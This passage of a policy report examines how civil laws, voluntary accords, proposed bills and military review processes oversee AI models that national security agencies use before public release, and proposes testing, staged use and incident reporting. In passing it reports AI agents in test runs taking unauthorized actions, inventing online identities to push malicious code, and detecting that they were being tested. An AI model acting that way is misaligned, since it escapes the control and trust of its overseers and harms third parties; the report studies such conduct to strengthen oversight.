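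National security systems are exempt. Federal law defines them to include systems that handle classified information or are used for intelligence, codebreaking, commanding troops or operating weapons. Ordinary administrative software, such as an unclassified payroll program, generally does not qualify just because the armed forces use it. The exemption therefore probably doesn't cover a chatbot that helps soldiers with travel forms, but such a chatbot would rarely be high-impact. The exemption does cover AI used to select targets, which is plainly high-impact.

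### The White House Accord

On 29 September 2026, President Trump and the heads of six AI companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, the administration's term for AI. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) describes four layers of safety checks that companies should have: internal controls during training and deployment, a team to check that the controls work, an independent external auditor, and a committee of independent directors to oversee them all.

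Because these checks begin during training, they should cover a model that the company later supplies only to a government agency. The Accord is voluntary and creates no new regulatory requirements, though Trump called it morally binding.

The companies also promised to work to ensure that their models do not "hack or access technical systems in unintended ways", as quoted in The Straits Times' *Trump, AI CEOs sign voluntary safety pact, back data centre expansion* (2026). If the NSA uses a model to break into a foreign network, that hacking is intended, but the promise would apply if the model went on to attack a network that nobody had told it to enter.

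*White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’* (Stan, 2026) reports the first deadlines. By 31 December 2026, each company must form its internal safety team, hire an external auditor and announce a timetable for technical controls. Minimum internal standards are due by 31 January 2027, and the companies aim to hold a board committee meeting to review compliance by the same date. The auditors have no deadline for finishing their work.

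The auditors will also need security clearances to examine classified uses. If an auditor without one applied on 31 December 2026 and waited 18 months, as Anthropic did, it could start inspecting classified work at the end of June 2028. A firm that already has clearance could start sooner, but the agency would still have to grant it access. Jay Clayton, the Director of National Intelligence, chairs the task force that agreed the deadlines with the companies, and Emil Michael of the Pentagon is one of its vice chairs, so the officials pressing companies for safety checks include representatives of their national security customers.

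Trump's June order set up voluntary early government access to AI models, but the government has not published the framework for it. *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private* (Nolan, 2026) reported in August that the framework came out of a White House meeting with leading AI companies. In September, AI policy advocates wrote to Trump, objecting to a "confidential process" that gives the government "priority access" and asking him to publish the framework (ARI, *Coalition Letter re Public Release of WH AI Framework*, 2026). Until he does, outsiders cannot check whether an agency that receives a model for review may also use it in operations.

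### Three proposals in Congress

In early December 2026, Congress was considering three substantial proposals on frontier AI, but none had become law. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) explains that each would create a new regulator in the Commerce Department and let the government block dangerous models. None would override stronger state laws.

#### FRONTIER

Representative Lori Trahan's FRONTIER Act is the least prescriptive. The July version (U.S. House of Representatives, *The FRONTIER Act*, 2026) excludes lawful federal activity from catastrophic risk, as California's SB 53 does. But it would require developers to report losses of control and unauthorised access to a model's weights even if nobody was hurt. *Congress moves at tech pace* notes that three of the bill's four kinds of critical safety incident require no harm. A harmless escape from a classified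 network could therefore count, though SB 53 would generally leave it out.

Reports would go to a new Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security, according to *FRONTIER Act Section by Section* (2026), from Rep. Trahan's office. A federal official could receive classified details more easily than a state emergency office could. The definitions in the July version of the bill, which Trahan has since revised, concern the model and its developer. They would therefore probably cover a model supplied only to an agency, but the developer would still have to learn of an incident to report it. The July version would also have set a uniform national standard to prevent a patchwork of state rules, according to *Obernolte, Trahan Introduce Bipartisan FRONTIER Act*, from Rep. Obernolte's office.

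#### MONITOR

Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act would require developers to get approval before releasing an advanced model. It may not cover a model supplied only to the NSA, because giving a model to one agency may not count as a release. If only a public launch counts, the agency could use the model for years without the developer applying for approval. Hashim and colleagues do not discuss a national security exemption in any of the three proposals, so an assessor should check the bill's definitions before relying on the bill.

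#### SAFE AI

The SAFE AI Act, a discussion draft with one Republican backer, is the strongest of the three. It would put government evaluators inside AI companies to test models before internal or external deployment. A developer's own staff would normally use a model before any customer did, so the tests should cover even a model meant only for an agency, unless the final text exempts it. The draft would also make developers liable when their models take unintended actions against third parties. This could in principle cover the hospital in the earlier example, but its owners would need evidence of what happened on a classified network.

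Most of the SAFE AI Act would take effect only after 18 months, though emergency powers to halt a model would take effect almost immediately. If agents' time horizon (the length of tasks they can handle) kept doubling every 3.6 months, it would be 32 times as long by the time the main rules began.

### Whether the exemptions are justified

Supporters of the exemptions can point out that defence is the state's own responsibility, since the EU's treaties leave national security to each member country. Mishcon de Reya's *Recital 24* shows that the Act's drafters considered public international law "the more appropriate legal framework" for military AI. The law of war already applies to an attack whatever software the attackers use. A public list of a model's intended uses could also warn an enemy, and a regulator's incident reports would be valuable to foreign spies. Most civilian inspectors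 also lack the clearances and experience to judge a targeting system.

Vogiatzoglou argues in *The AI Act National Security Exception* that the Act's national security exemption goes further than EU case law allows. The EU's highest court has held that EU rules apply when a government protects national security by imposing obligations on private companies. The exemption applies regardless of who does the work, so a future ruling could narrow it. That would matter a great deal because private companies build most of the AI models that governments use.

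National security is also hard to separate from public security, which includes ordinary policing and is within the Act's scope. The abstract of *The AI Act National Security Exception* suggests that this difficulty might limit the exemption's effect, but warns of more legal uncertainty. Data protection law also provides some protection. According to the essay on Verfassungsblog, the only AI systems that fall entirely outside it are those that process no personal data, or only the data of people outside the EU. It would therefore do little for people in Iran or Gaza if a European army used their data to choose targets.

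The argument from military law is weaker for software faults than for attacks. The law of war restricts whom an army may strike, but does not require the army to tell a supplier that its model misreads satellite images. If a civilian rescue service uses the same model, the model may keep misreading images there too.

Secrecy is a good reason to limit who receives a report, but not to skip the report. California and New York already keep incident reports confidential. A law could also require an agency to tell the developer about a fault without describing the operation. The developer could then fix the model for everyone, and the public would not learn whom the agency had been watching. This would not work when the agency wanted to exploit the fault, as the NSA did with EternalBlue.

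The table shows how far each measure would reach if an agency got a model before the public did.

| Law or proposal | Whom it binds | What triggers the duty | Is early government use covered? |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | Suppliers and users of AI systems, and developers of general-purpose models | Mostly supply or use in the EU | Not if the system is only for defence or national security, but dual-use products must comply |
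| Council of Europe convention | Countries that ratify it | AI activities that could affect human rights, democracy or the rule of law | Defence is excluded, and other national security work is optional |
| California's SB 53 | Frontier developers | Supply to any third party, or discovery of an incident | Partly, but a federal contract can override it |
| New York's RAISE Act, from 1 January 2027 | Frontier developers whose model has a link to New York | Supply to any third party, or reasonable belief that an incident has occurred | Partly, and federal secrecy law still applies |
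| Federal rules on agencies' AI use | Federal agencies | High-impact use | Not in national security systems |
| White House Accord | Six companies, voluntarily | Training and deployment | In principle, but auditors need clearance and permission to see classified use |
| FRONTIER Act, July version | Frontier developers | Incidents, including some without harm | Probably in part, if the developer learns of the incident |
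| MONITOR Act | Developers of advanced models | Release | Only if supplying an agency counts as release |
| SAFE AI Act, discussion draft | Frontier developers | Internal or external deployment | Probably, unless the final text exempts it |

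## Finding which military and intelligence oversight applies

Because civilian AI laws mostly exempt national security, the people best placed to catch a faulty system there are military lawyers, testers, commanders, inspectors and members of Congress. Several of their checks apply only to weapons, so an assessor should find out early whether the system counts as a weapon or only advises the people who use one.

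### Before use

#### Legal review of new weapons

Article 36 of Additional Protocol I, a 1977 treaty on the law of war, requires member countries to determine whether a new weapon, or a new "means or method of warfare", would break international law in some or all circumstances. Countries need not publish the results. The United States signed the treaty but never ratified it. It still reviews new weapons, under a policy dating from 1974. Lawyers in each armed service conduct the reviews, and the service should not acquire a weapon that fails.

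These lawyers can see classified designs and test results, but they mainly ask whether troops could ever use the weapon lawfully. A rifle passes, even though a soldier can shoot a civilian with it. For a targeting program, the answer depends largely on how often it is wrong in particular conditions, and the lawyers have to get those error rates from testers. If the developer replaces the model a few months later, their earlier answer may no longer hold.

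Software that recommends targets may get no review, because the American policy covers weapons and weapon systems. The treaty's phrase "means or method of warfare" is broader, and some lawyers think it includes such software.

The policy still seems to be in force. The Department of Defense's *DTM-26-001* (2026), a June memo on public affairs, lists the directive on the law of war among its references. The lawyers' independence is less certain. In February 2025, Hegseth dismissed the top lawyers of the Army and the Air Force and said he did not want lawyers to be roadblocks.

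#### Directive 3000.09

The strictest advance check is a Pentagon policy, the Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), usually known as Directive 3000.09. An autonomous weapon, as the directive defines it, can select and attack targets without further action by an operator once someone has activated it. Basumallik, Jumper and Arnold (2026), in *The NDAA*, describe the usual procedure:

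1. Before formal development, the under secretaries for policy and for research and the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff must all approve the weapon.
2. Before deployment, the under secretary for policy and the vice chairman must approve it again, this time with the under secretary for acquisition.
3. If there is an urgent military need, any of these officials can ask the deputy secretary to waive the requirements.

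Any official who must sign off on a weapon can hold it up by refusing, unless the deputy secretary grants a waiver. Emil Michael, the under secretary for research, is one of those who sign before development, and his department also runs much of the Pentagon's drive for faster AI.

The weapon must let people exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". A commander can assess an area, decide to send the weapon there and let it choose its targets, without anyone having to steer it or approve each shot. Liang (2026) points out in *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* that the phrase has never had a clear definition.

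The directive does not cover cyber tools, unarmed vehicles or anything else that is not a weapon system. Weapons that attack only targets an operator has selected normally need no senior review. A program that picks out a house as a target and sends the address to an officer therefore doesn't go through that review, even though its mistakes can kill civilians just as an autonomous drone's can.

CSIS's *Defining Autonomy* proposes treating the software that links finding a target to attacking it as a weapon system in its own right. That would close the gap, but it could also cover many more programs, and three senior officials cannot examine every update to all of them. Just Security's *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul* favours tightening the current definitions.

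In June 2026, the White House ordered the Pentagon to update the directive by 3 September and to review it every year, so an assessor should check which version is in force. Senator Ruben Gallego feared that a hurried revision could mean less testing and less room for human judgment, and he asked Hegseth how he would prevent that (Gallego, 2026).

Outsiders can't tell how often the review stops anything. DefenseScoop's *After 3000.09 update, DOD stays quiet on lethal autonomous weapon reviews* (2023) reported that a Pentagon spokesperson would not discuss any particular weapon. Nearly three years later, DefenseScoop's *Lawmaker questions Pentagon's plan to revise autonomous weapons policy* (2026) still described the department as "largely unforthcoming".

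#### Operational testing

DOT&E, the testing office that failed the Predator, examines whether weapons work under realistic conditions. It sees classified test data and reports to both the secretary and Congress. By law, a major weapons programme cannot go into full production until DOT&E has reported on its tests, but the Pentagon can then go ahead even if the report is bad.

In May 2025, Hegseth ordered the office to shrink from 94 staff to 46 and to give up its contractors. It had 173 programmes on its list that year, according to Legis1. If all the remaining staff worked on assessments, each would have almost four programmes, compared with fewer than two before the cut. The administration's latest budget request would also reduce the office's funding by two thirds, Liang reports.

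Coverage is thinnest for the Pentagon's fastest-moving programmes. Congress gave DOT&E $10.6 million in fiscal 2024 to oversee more of the programmes that skip the usual steps of weapons buying. By February 2026, its oversight list included 15 of roughly 110 such programmes, according to Defense News' *Pentagon’s push to field weapons faster risks outrunning its own oversight*, which draws on a report by the Government Accountability Office (GAO), Congress's audit agency. A commercial model that the Pentagon obtains through a prototype contract may never be added to that list, in which case its main examination would be the testing that precedes accreditation.

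The Pentagon also has a division for responsible AI, inside the chief AI office. Oliverio (2026), in *Pentagon AI oversight office struggles to keep pace with department’s ambitions*, reports that GAO found three of the division's ten posts filled in February 2026. By April, 29 of the 64 efforts in the department's 2022 responsible AI plan were still incomplete, and the council that coordinates the work had not met between late 2024 and August 2025. Officials blamed other priorities, including writing guidance on generative AI. Eisner (2026), in *The Pentagon's guidelines for "responsible AI" aren't always followed, report shows*, adds that officials told GAO their AI weapons and projects did not always closely follow the department's guidelines, so the existence of a guideline is poor evidence that anyone applied it.

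#### The 2024 memorandum and its replacement

Until June 2026, rules also covered advisory software. They began with the *National Security Memorandum on Advancing the United States' Leadership in Artificial Intelligence* (Biden, 2024) and a framework the White House issued with it. The framework banned a few uses and set minimum safeguards for others it classed as high-impact. The high-impact uses included labelling someone a suspected terrorist when the label could affect that person's safety or liberty. An agency had to test such a system in realistic conditions, train its operators and monitor it afterwards, though the agency's chief AI officer could grant waivers.

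Neither document still stands, because Trump's June 2026 memorandum cancelled Biden's "and associated guidance", which would include the framework. The White House ordered a replacement policy on AI in national security systems, also due by 3 September, along with a classified annex. The policy should resemble the rules for civilian agencies "to the extent appropriate". If it follows those rules closely, it could restore testing before high-impact uses, but the officials writing it could also decide that very little of the civilian text is appropriate.

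*White House Publishes National Security Presidential Memorandum, Removing Guardrails on AI* (2026), by the privacy group EPIC, accuses Trump of paying "lip service" to civil liberties. This is a little harsh on testing and control, since his memorandum requires agencies to test AI and to be able to monitor it and correct what it does. However, the published text does not set a standard that a system must meet before an agency relies on it. The text also defines "AI incident response", which covers detecting and repairing malfunctions, but none of its orders use the term.

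### During use

Commanders can stop a system fastest, since they can tell their staff to switch it off. They also issue or pass on rules of engagement, the orders that set out when troops may use force and who must approve it. For a planned strike, staff normally have to identify the target, estimate the harm to civilians and get permission from an officer authorized to order an attack. The White House holds commanders accountable for lawful use of AI.

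Human approval is a weaker safeguard when the person approving has little time. One of the Israeli officers who described Lavender, an AI targeting system, said he spent about 20 seconds on each target. Training can also discourage people from questioning a system. After US Patriot missile crews shot down two friendly aircraft in Iraq in 2003, a Pentagon advisory board found that the crews had been taught to trust the system's software.

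An assessor can estimate the most time reviewers could spend. If *R* reviewers each work *h* hours and receive *N* recommendations, they have

60*Rh*/*N* minutes for each one.

A team of 20 working 12 hours on 1,000 targets would have at most about 14 minutes per target. The Iran war began with more than 1,000 targets in a day, but staff had probably prepared many of them beforehand, so this calculation doesn't measure how long anyone spent on those.

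A reviewer who sees only the data the software used, such as the outdated record of the school in Minab, needs a recent image, a different source or a colleague who knows the area, rather than more time.

Rejection rates are a useful test of whether reviewers are really checking recommendations. Suppose 10 in every 100 recommendations are wrong and reviewers reject only one. Even if that rejection was correct, 9 of the 99 they approved were wrong. A command can estimate its error rate only if it independently checks a sample of its recommendations, as the Israeli army reportedly did before it began using Lavender widely.

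### After use

#### Inspectors general

The Pentagon and the intelligence agencies have inspectors general, officials who investigate waste, abuse and failure from inside. They can read classified records and interview staff, but they cannot order a command to stop using a system. The secretary of defence can block the Pentagon inspector general's investigations to protect intelligence or secret operations, but then has to explain the decision to Congress.

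The DoD Office of Inspector General published an evaluation in fiscal 2025, and an official of the chief AI office neither agreed nor disagreed with its recommendations. The inspectors closed one recommendation after he supplied a plan that the department's own strategy already required. Obtaining the plan was useful, but it falls well short of stopping a deployment. In January 2025, Trump dismissed the Pentagon's inspector general and more than a dozen other inspectors general, so their successors know that they could lose their jobs too.

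#### Investigations of civilian harm

When someone reports that a strike hurt civilians, the military command responsible normally assesses the report itself. It has the video, messages and target file, which outside investigators usually lack, but it also has an interest in what the assessment finds. A Pentagon instruction of December 2023 set common rules for these assessments, and the June 2026 public affairs memo still cites it. But in 2025, Hegseth moved to close the offices that specialised in preventing and investigating civilian harm.

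#### Congress and its auditors

The armed services committees oversee the Pentagon, and the intelligence committees oversee the spy agencies. By law, the agencies must keep the intelligence committees "fully and currently informed", including about significant intelligence failures. The law sets no fixed number of days for this, and the agency first judges what is significant. The Pentagon, by contrast, must notify the defence committees, which include the armed services committees, within 48 hours of a lethal operation outside a declared war zone. A similar 48-hour rule applies to its use of cyber weapons, which Directive 3000.09 does not cover.

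Committees can demand documents and hold secret hearings. They can also cut off funding, but that usually takes legislation, so it is a slow way to stop a faulty program.

GAO can give the committees detailed information, but it is usually out of date. When GAO published its findings on the responsible AI division in October 2026, its staffing figures were eight months old. If agents' time horizon doubles every 3.6 months, it grows almost fivefold in eight months.

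#### Courts and state secrets

People harmed by secret AI use can sue, but the state secrets privilege may stop their case. It lets the government withhold evidence if disclosing it would endanger national security, and a judge may dismiss the case if it cannot continue without that evidence. The Supreme Court recognised the privilege in 1953, after the Air Force refused to give its accident report to the widows of men killed in a plane crash. When the report became public decades later, it described poor maintenance and contained little that seemed secret.

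Khaled el-Masri's case is closer to a targeting error. In 2004, the CIA held el-Masri, a German citizen, in Afghanistan for four months after confusing him with a terrorist suspect who had a similar name. American courts dismissed his suit because it would have exposed state secrets. The CIA's inspector general later found that the agency had detained him without enough evidence. This internal check worked because the inspector general could read the file, but it did not get el-Masri a hearing.

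| Check | What can the people doing it see? | Can they stop a deployment? | Does it cover software that only advises? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Legal review | Classified designs and tests | Yes, for weapons | Often not |
| Directive 3000.09 | The whole programme | Yes, unless the deputy secretary waives it | No |
| DOT&E | Classified test data | It can delay full production of major programmes | Only if it is on the office's list |
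| Commanders | The recommendation and other intelligence | Yes, immediately | Yes |
| Inspectors general | Most secret records, unless the secretary objects | No | Yes |
| Civilian harm investigators | Strike records, and sometimes the software's | No | Yes, if they ask about it |
| Congress and GAO | What they are told, and what they can obtain | Congress can, through money or legislation | Yes |
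| Courts | What the government does not withhold as secret | Rarely | Yes, if someone can bring a case |

### What the annual defence bills add

Congress has used its annual defence bill to require more information about Directive 3000.09. According to Basumallik and colleagues, the fiscal 2024 act requires a briefing within 30 days of any change to the directive. The 2025 act requires annual reports until the end of 2029 on lethal autonomous weapons that the Pentagon approves or deploys. The 2026 act, the latest in force, requires the Pentagon to tell the defence committees within 30 days when it waives the directive. Each notice must be unclassified, name the weapon or technology, and give the reason for the waiver and its expected duration. The Pentagon need not send another notice if it extends the waiver.

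The 2026 act also requires a common method for assessing the Pentagon's AI models, due in June 2027, and the first assessments of major systems by January 2028. Basumallik and colleagues found a gap in the definition of a major system, which must have at least 500 users a year. The definition covers a chatbot for travel forms but not a tool used by 40 hackers or targeting specialists. Small units like these are also the most likely to get a capability early and to ignore its cost.

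For longer-term risks, the act requires a steering committee on advanced AI, which must report by 31 January 2027. The committee has no staff or budget of its own and has to meet only once every three months. At the end of June 2026, three months after the deadline for setting it up, there was no public information on whether it existed.

In early December 2026, Congress had not yet passed the 2027 bill. Liang reports that the Senate committee's draft would write the directive's review into law. This could matter because Hegseth's Barrier Removal Board can waive only requirements that are not in statute. The Senate draft would also require systems to let a person intervene and to record the data and logic behind their choice of targets. The Pentagon would have to keep a repository of failures, unintended behaviour and near misses. The House Armed Services Committee has proposed its own AI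 incident and vulnerability reporting programme. The House draft gives the Pentagon a year to update its policy on autonomy and leaves it more discretion.

An incident repository would be the most useful addition for the safety margin, if testers and other commands could search it.

### The United Kingdom

Britain has ratified Additional Protocol I, so it is bound by treaty to review new weapons under Article 36. Military lawyers carry out the reviews and do not routinely publish them. The Ministry of Defence's 2024 rules on dependable AI are broader than Directive 3000.09 because they apply to AI in general, including software that is not a weapon. But they are ministry policy, so ministers can change them.

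Independent judges play a larger part in British intelligence work. A judicial commissioner must approve most interception warrants before they take effect, but does not approve military strikes. British courts can also hear some secret evidence in a closed session, which the claimant must leave while a security-cleared lawyer represents their interests. A case like el-Masri's could therefore continue in Britain where an American court would dismiss it, but the claimant might never learn why he had won or lost.

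Britain records civilian harm poorly. For years, the Ministry of Defence acknowledged only one civilian death in its air campaign against Islamic State in Iraq and Syria. Better courts do little for a family if the state does not accept that its bomb killed anyone.

### How one wrong name would travel

Suppose a US military command uses a commercial AI agent on a classified network to search for militants outside any declared war zone. The agent merges the records of two men with the same name and marks a farmer as a courier for an armed group. The table shows how the mistake could unfold on a plausible timetable, in which the 48-hour notice is the only fixed deadline.

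| Day | What happens | Who has to hear about it | Would they learn of the agent's error? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | The agent flags the farmer | The analyst on duty | No, it looks like any other recommendation |
| 1 | An officer reads the agent's summary and approves a strike | The commander | No |
| 2 | A drone kills the farmer | Senior officers | No |
| 4 | The 48-hour notice falls due | The defence committees | No, since nobody has noticed it |
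| 9 | His family says he was a farmer | The command, which should assess the report | Only if the assessors examine how he became a target |
| 40 | An analyst finds the merged records | The analyst's superiors | Yes |
| 70 | The command confirms that it killed a civilian | Senior officers, and possibly the defence committees | Yes, if the report mentions the agent |

Directive 3000.09 adds no requirements here, because the agent only gave advice. An intelligence agency that had run the agent would have to tell the intelligence committees about a significant failure, probably some time after day 40. If anyone had credible information that the strike broke the law of war, a separate Pentagon rule would require a report up the chain of command. An honest mistake is not necessarily a violation, so that rule might not apply.

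No general rule requires the command to tell the developer, and secrecy would limit what any company engineer working there could pass on. California's law would probably not require a report from the developer either, because an officer approved the strike.

Telling the developer would not by itself fix the classified copy. The White House requires agencies to make sure that no company can materially change a system they depend on without the government's knowledge and approval. The developer might correct the public model in a week while the command's version kept merging names until officials accepted the update. Agencies could keep this protection against supplier interference and still set a deadline for approving safety fixes.

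The public would hear about the farmer on day 9 if a local reporter wrote about him. It would learn about the agent's role only if the command chose to disclose it, or if someone leaked it, as happened with Maven.

If the analyst had spotted the merged records on day 0, even fewer people would know about the fault, because there would have been no strike, no notice to Congress and no grieving family. The fault would still be the same, and it could be shared before anyone was killed. Under the Senate draft, the Pentagon would at least record the near miss.

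### Whether it is weaker than civilian regulation

There is a strong case that military oversight is stricter for weapons that choose their own targets. Directive 3000.09 requires officials who can see classified tests to sign off at two stages, while California and New York do not require a developer to get anyone's permission before supplying a frontier model. Commanders can also discipline or court-martial staff who ignore orders, and testers with clearances can examine uses that a civilian regulator would never hear about.

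Advisory software gets far less oversight. The 2024 framework covered some of the most dangerous uses, but Trump cancelled it before its replacement was ready. The remaining oversight is mostly pre-accreditation testing and approval by commanders, whose staff may have little time to check. The Pentagon could supervise this software more closely than any regulator could, because it owns the records and employs the users. It does not seem to have made this a priority, given GAO's figures on unfilled posts and unfinished work.

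The lawyers, testers and inspectors are also not fully independent, because they work inside a system whose leaders can dismiss them, cut their staff or waive many of their rules. Companies put pressure on their own safety staff too, but a civilian regulator does not work for the company it regulates. Congress is the closest equivalent to an outside regulator, but it learns most of what it knows about the agencies from the agencies themselves.

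Access to secrets helps investigators find a fault, but secrecy then keeps what they find from the developer and civilian users. An assessor of classified advisory software should therefore allow for the military repairing its own copy within months, but should not count that time as a safety margin for anyone else unless a named official is required to share the finding.

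## Choosing safeguards that do not depend on price

When a buyer ignores cost, a high price no longer provides time to find faults, so other measures have to provide that time or limit the harm. Testing, staged use, incident reports, contract terms, notice to legislators and spending on assurance can each do some of this, whatever the AI system costs.

### Testing by a government body

Before an agency runs a model on a classified network, government scientists can try to make it fail. They can test it with secret data that the developer may not see, and they can test a version with weakened safeguards to learn what the model might do at its worst.

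In the United States, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), tests AI models. By May 2026 it had completed more than 40 evaluations, some of them on unreleased models, according to NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing*. Developers often gave it models with reduced safeguards or none, and its agreements with them allow testing in classified settings.

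The centre has since become the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI), and it is struggling. ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026) reports that it gets $10 million a year, has no permanent leader and has stopped publishing its research. According to two former officials, the White House recently asked the centre's staff to report informally to a White House office. NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Evaluating SI-Driven Uplift* (2026) announced draft guidance for public comment on 24 November, but guidance on how to test models does not show how a particular model performed. Britain's AISI says it has £66 million a year and more than 100 technical staff.

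This kind of testing is good at finding dangerous abilities and common faults. In July 2026, AISI ran 122 cyber tests, and agents took 19 unauthorized actions in 10 of them, according to eWeek's *UK Weighs Statutory AI Pre-Deployment Testing Amid Agent Security Incidents* (2026). In the worst case, an agent running on Mythos 5 invented online identities and tried, unsuccessfully, to persuade a volunteer on a real software project to accept malicious code. Running 122 tests has a 95% chance of revealing a fault that occurs in one run out of 41, but only about a 1% chance if the fault occurs in one run out of 10,000.

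According to the law firm Pinsent Masons, AISI had given the agents internet access, switched off some safeguards and not told them explicitly what was off limits. The 8% failure rate is therefore a poor forecast for ordinary customers. It may be a better forecast for an agency, which is also likely to want network access and fewer refusals.

Testers working for a buyer who ignores cost also need a computing budget as large as the buyer's. AISI has shown that standard evaluations cap how much computing an agent may use, and that raising the cap changes which tasks the agent can do. If the testers keep the usual cap, they are examining a weaker system than the buyer will run.

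The delay can be short. President Trump's June order allows up to 30 days for early government access, and testers could work during accreditation. The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) warns that 30 days may be too short to identify some risks, and that developers can decline to take part.

A more serious worry is that the testers answer to the buyer. Under the June order, the NSA's director helps set the secret threshold for the most capable models and also decides which models meet it. The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) objects that nobody outside can catch a mistake, and proposes using federally funded research centres such as MIT's Lincoln Laboratory as assessors. These centres don't depend on developers' money and already have secure buildings and suitable staff. But they work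 under Defense Department contracts, so the testers would be independent of the developer but much less independent of the military. Testers would be harder to pressure if they had their own budget from Congress and a duty to send it their results.

### Staged use with a limit on failures

An agency can begin with work where mistakes do little harm and staff can undo them, and move on to riskier work only when the system has failed rarely enough. The NSA did something like this with Mythos, trying it on its own systems before exploring offensive uses, though it has not published any failure rate it required at each step. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025) describes the capability thresholds in the safety policies that twelve AI companies have published. Those thresholds concern what a model can do, so an agency also needs limits on how often the system fails.

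To set a limit, it can divide the number of serious failures it would tolerate in a year by the number of uses it expects that year. If it would tolerate one failure in 10,000 uses, it needs evidence that the true rate is no higher. If no checked task fails, the number of tasks needed for 95% confidence is about three divided by the limit. The limits below are only examples.

| Use | Highest acceptable rate of serious failure | Checked tasks needed, if none fails | Time at 100 checks a day |
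|---|---|---|---|
| Sorting documents that staff will read anyway | 1 in 100 | 300 | 3 days |
| Drafting reports that influence decisions | 1 in 1,000 | 3,000 | 1 month |
| Acting without approval, where staff can undo the action | 1 in 10,000 | 30,000 | 10 months |

The delay comes from checking the AI's answers, so a richer agency can shorten it only by finding more people who can tell right ones from wrong ones.

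Good results at one stage may not predict good results at the next. An agent that summarises documents well might be bad at choosing which ship to stop, and a model may behave better when it recognises a test. In 2026, an agent in a sealed AISI test environment worked out the organisation's name and part of its recent research activity, despite countermeasures. An agency can avoid much of this problem by running the agent on real high-stakes cases while people do the same work and nobody acts on the agent's answers. This exposes faults in the agency's own data that outside testers would miss, and gives the model fewer clues that it is being tested.

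### A confidential route for incident reports

In December 1974, a TWA airliner descended too early on its approach to Washington and hit a mountain, killing all 92 people aboard. Six weeks earlier, a United Airlines crew had made the same mistake and narrowly avoided a crash. United had warned its own pilots, but the warning did not reach TWA's pilots.

The US aviation regulator responded by setting up a confidential reporting system, which NASA has run since 1976. Pilots and controllers report their mistakes and near misses to NASA, which removes the names and circulates the lessons. People trust the system partly because NASA cannot fine them. The regulator also generally waives penalties for unintentional violations that people report within ten days, but this protection does not cover accidents or crimes.

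The nuclear industry learned a similar lesson. In 1977, a valve stuck open at the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio, and the operators misread the situation and cut back the emergency cooling water. The reactor was at low power and was not damaged. An engineer at the manufacturer urged the company to warn other plants, but no adequate warning had reached the operators of Three Mile Island by March 1979, when much the same sequence melted part of a reactor core there. American utilities then founded the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations, through which they confidentially share reports of such incidents.

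A channel from agencies to AI developers could work like this:

1. An analyst reports a fault to a small office with security clearances and no part in the operation. Honest mistakes bring no punishment.
2. The office removes the people, places and methods, and reproduces the fault with invented data.
3. It sends the invented example to the developer, with a date by which it expects a reply.
4. It warns other agencies that use the same model, and tells the analyst what came of the report.

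If an agent merged the records of a farmer and a militant with the same name, the developer would receive an example involving two fictional men who share a name, with no mention of a strike. This reporting channel does not delay deployment. It is most useful for rare faults, which a single agency may see only once and dismiss as a fluke.

Parts of it exist. *Executive Order 14409* (2026) sets up a clearinghouse through which agencies and companies find software vulnerabilities and distribute patches, but the Congressional Research Service found that the Treasury had not specifically requested money for it. AISI has studied how to adapt software bug disclosure to AI safeguards. It also disclosed its own July incident within nine days of the last test, in its *Incident Report*. That was easier for a research body than it would be for an agency in the middle of an operation.

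An agency may prefer to keep a flaw secret so that it can use it, as the NSA did with EternalBlue. But a fault that makes an agency's own agent misidentify people mainly hurts the agency, which has good reason to want it fixed. For flaws that an agency could exploit in other people's systems, officials outside the operational unit could decide whether to keep the secret, and any permission to do so could expire after, say, 90 days. Now that several developers have models like Mythos, such secrets may soon lose their value.

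### Contract terms

A contract can bind a buyer who ignores cost if its terms concern something other than money. It could limit the system's first uses, require the agency to keep logs, set a deadline for approving safety updates, and name the failures after which officials must withdraw the system.

Trump's June memorandum restricts what a supplier can ask for by ruling out unapproved changes and any arrangement that lets a company disable a system that troops depend on. The White House also orders agencies to end contracts with companies that repeatedly violate this policy, with exceptions of up to a year. The government therefore has to control the off switch, but a supplier can still ask the agency to say in advance when it would use the switch.

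In his essay in *What Trump's National Security AI Memo Gets Right—and Leaves Unresolved* (Nguyen and Horowitz), Vinh Nguyen, formerly the NSA's chief responsible AI officer, thinks the memorandum makes assurance a term of the contract, so that agencies must test a system before deployment, monitor it, and be able to cut it off "the moment it goes wrong". Crowell & Moring's *National Security Memorandum Aims to Accelerate Deployment of AI and Streamline Procurement* (2026) also expects the memorandum's principles to become contract requirements.

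These terms deal with known but unfixed faults and with new ones that arrive in an update. Negotiating them might take weeks, though an agency can reuse the wording. The Pentagon took more than six months to replace Claude, so a contractual promise of immediate withdrawal is of little use unless the agency has tested another way of doing the work.

Anthropic's experience suggests that a powerful customer can punish a supplier for its terms, but that dispute was about which lawful purposes the military could pursue. A deadline for installing a fix lets commanders choose their missions, and the administration has already demanded AI that is reliable and controllable. If officials still refused such a clause, Congress would have to require it. Nguyen wants Congress to write the memorandum's assurance and accountability measures into law.

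### Notice to legislators within a fixed time

Congress already receives notice of certain lethal operations and autonomous-weapon waivers by fixed deadlines. A similar law for advisory software could require notice within seven days of its first operational use and within seven days of a serious incident. Giving notice would take officials a few hours and need not delay anything.

Agency heads who let a banned supplier stay on must tell two of the president's assistants within 30 days. The June memorandum does not require them to tell Congress. Horowitz doubts that people will trust this White House to carry out its own accountability rules, which is a good reason to send the notices to someone outside it.

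Notice exposes problems in how an organisation behaves, rather than technical faults. Examples include a third waiver for the same system, or a series of incidents that officials have treated as unrelated. Notice also gives overseers the date of first serious use, which they need to work out how much safety margin is left.

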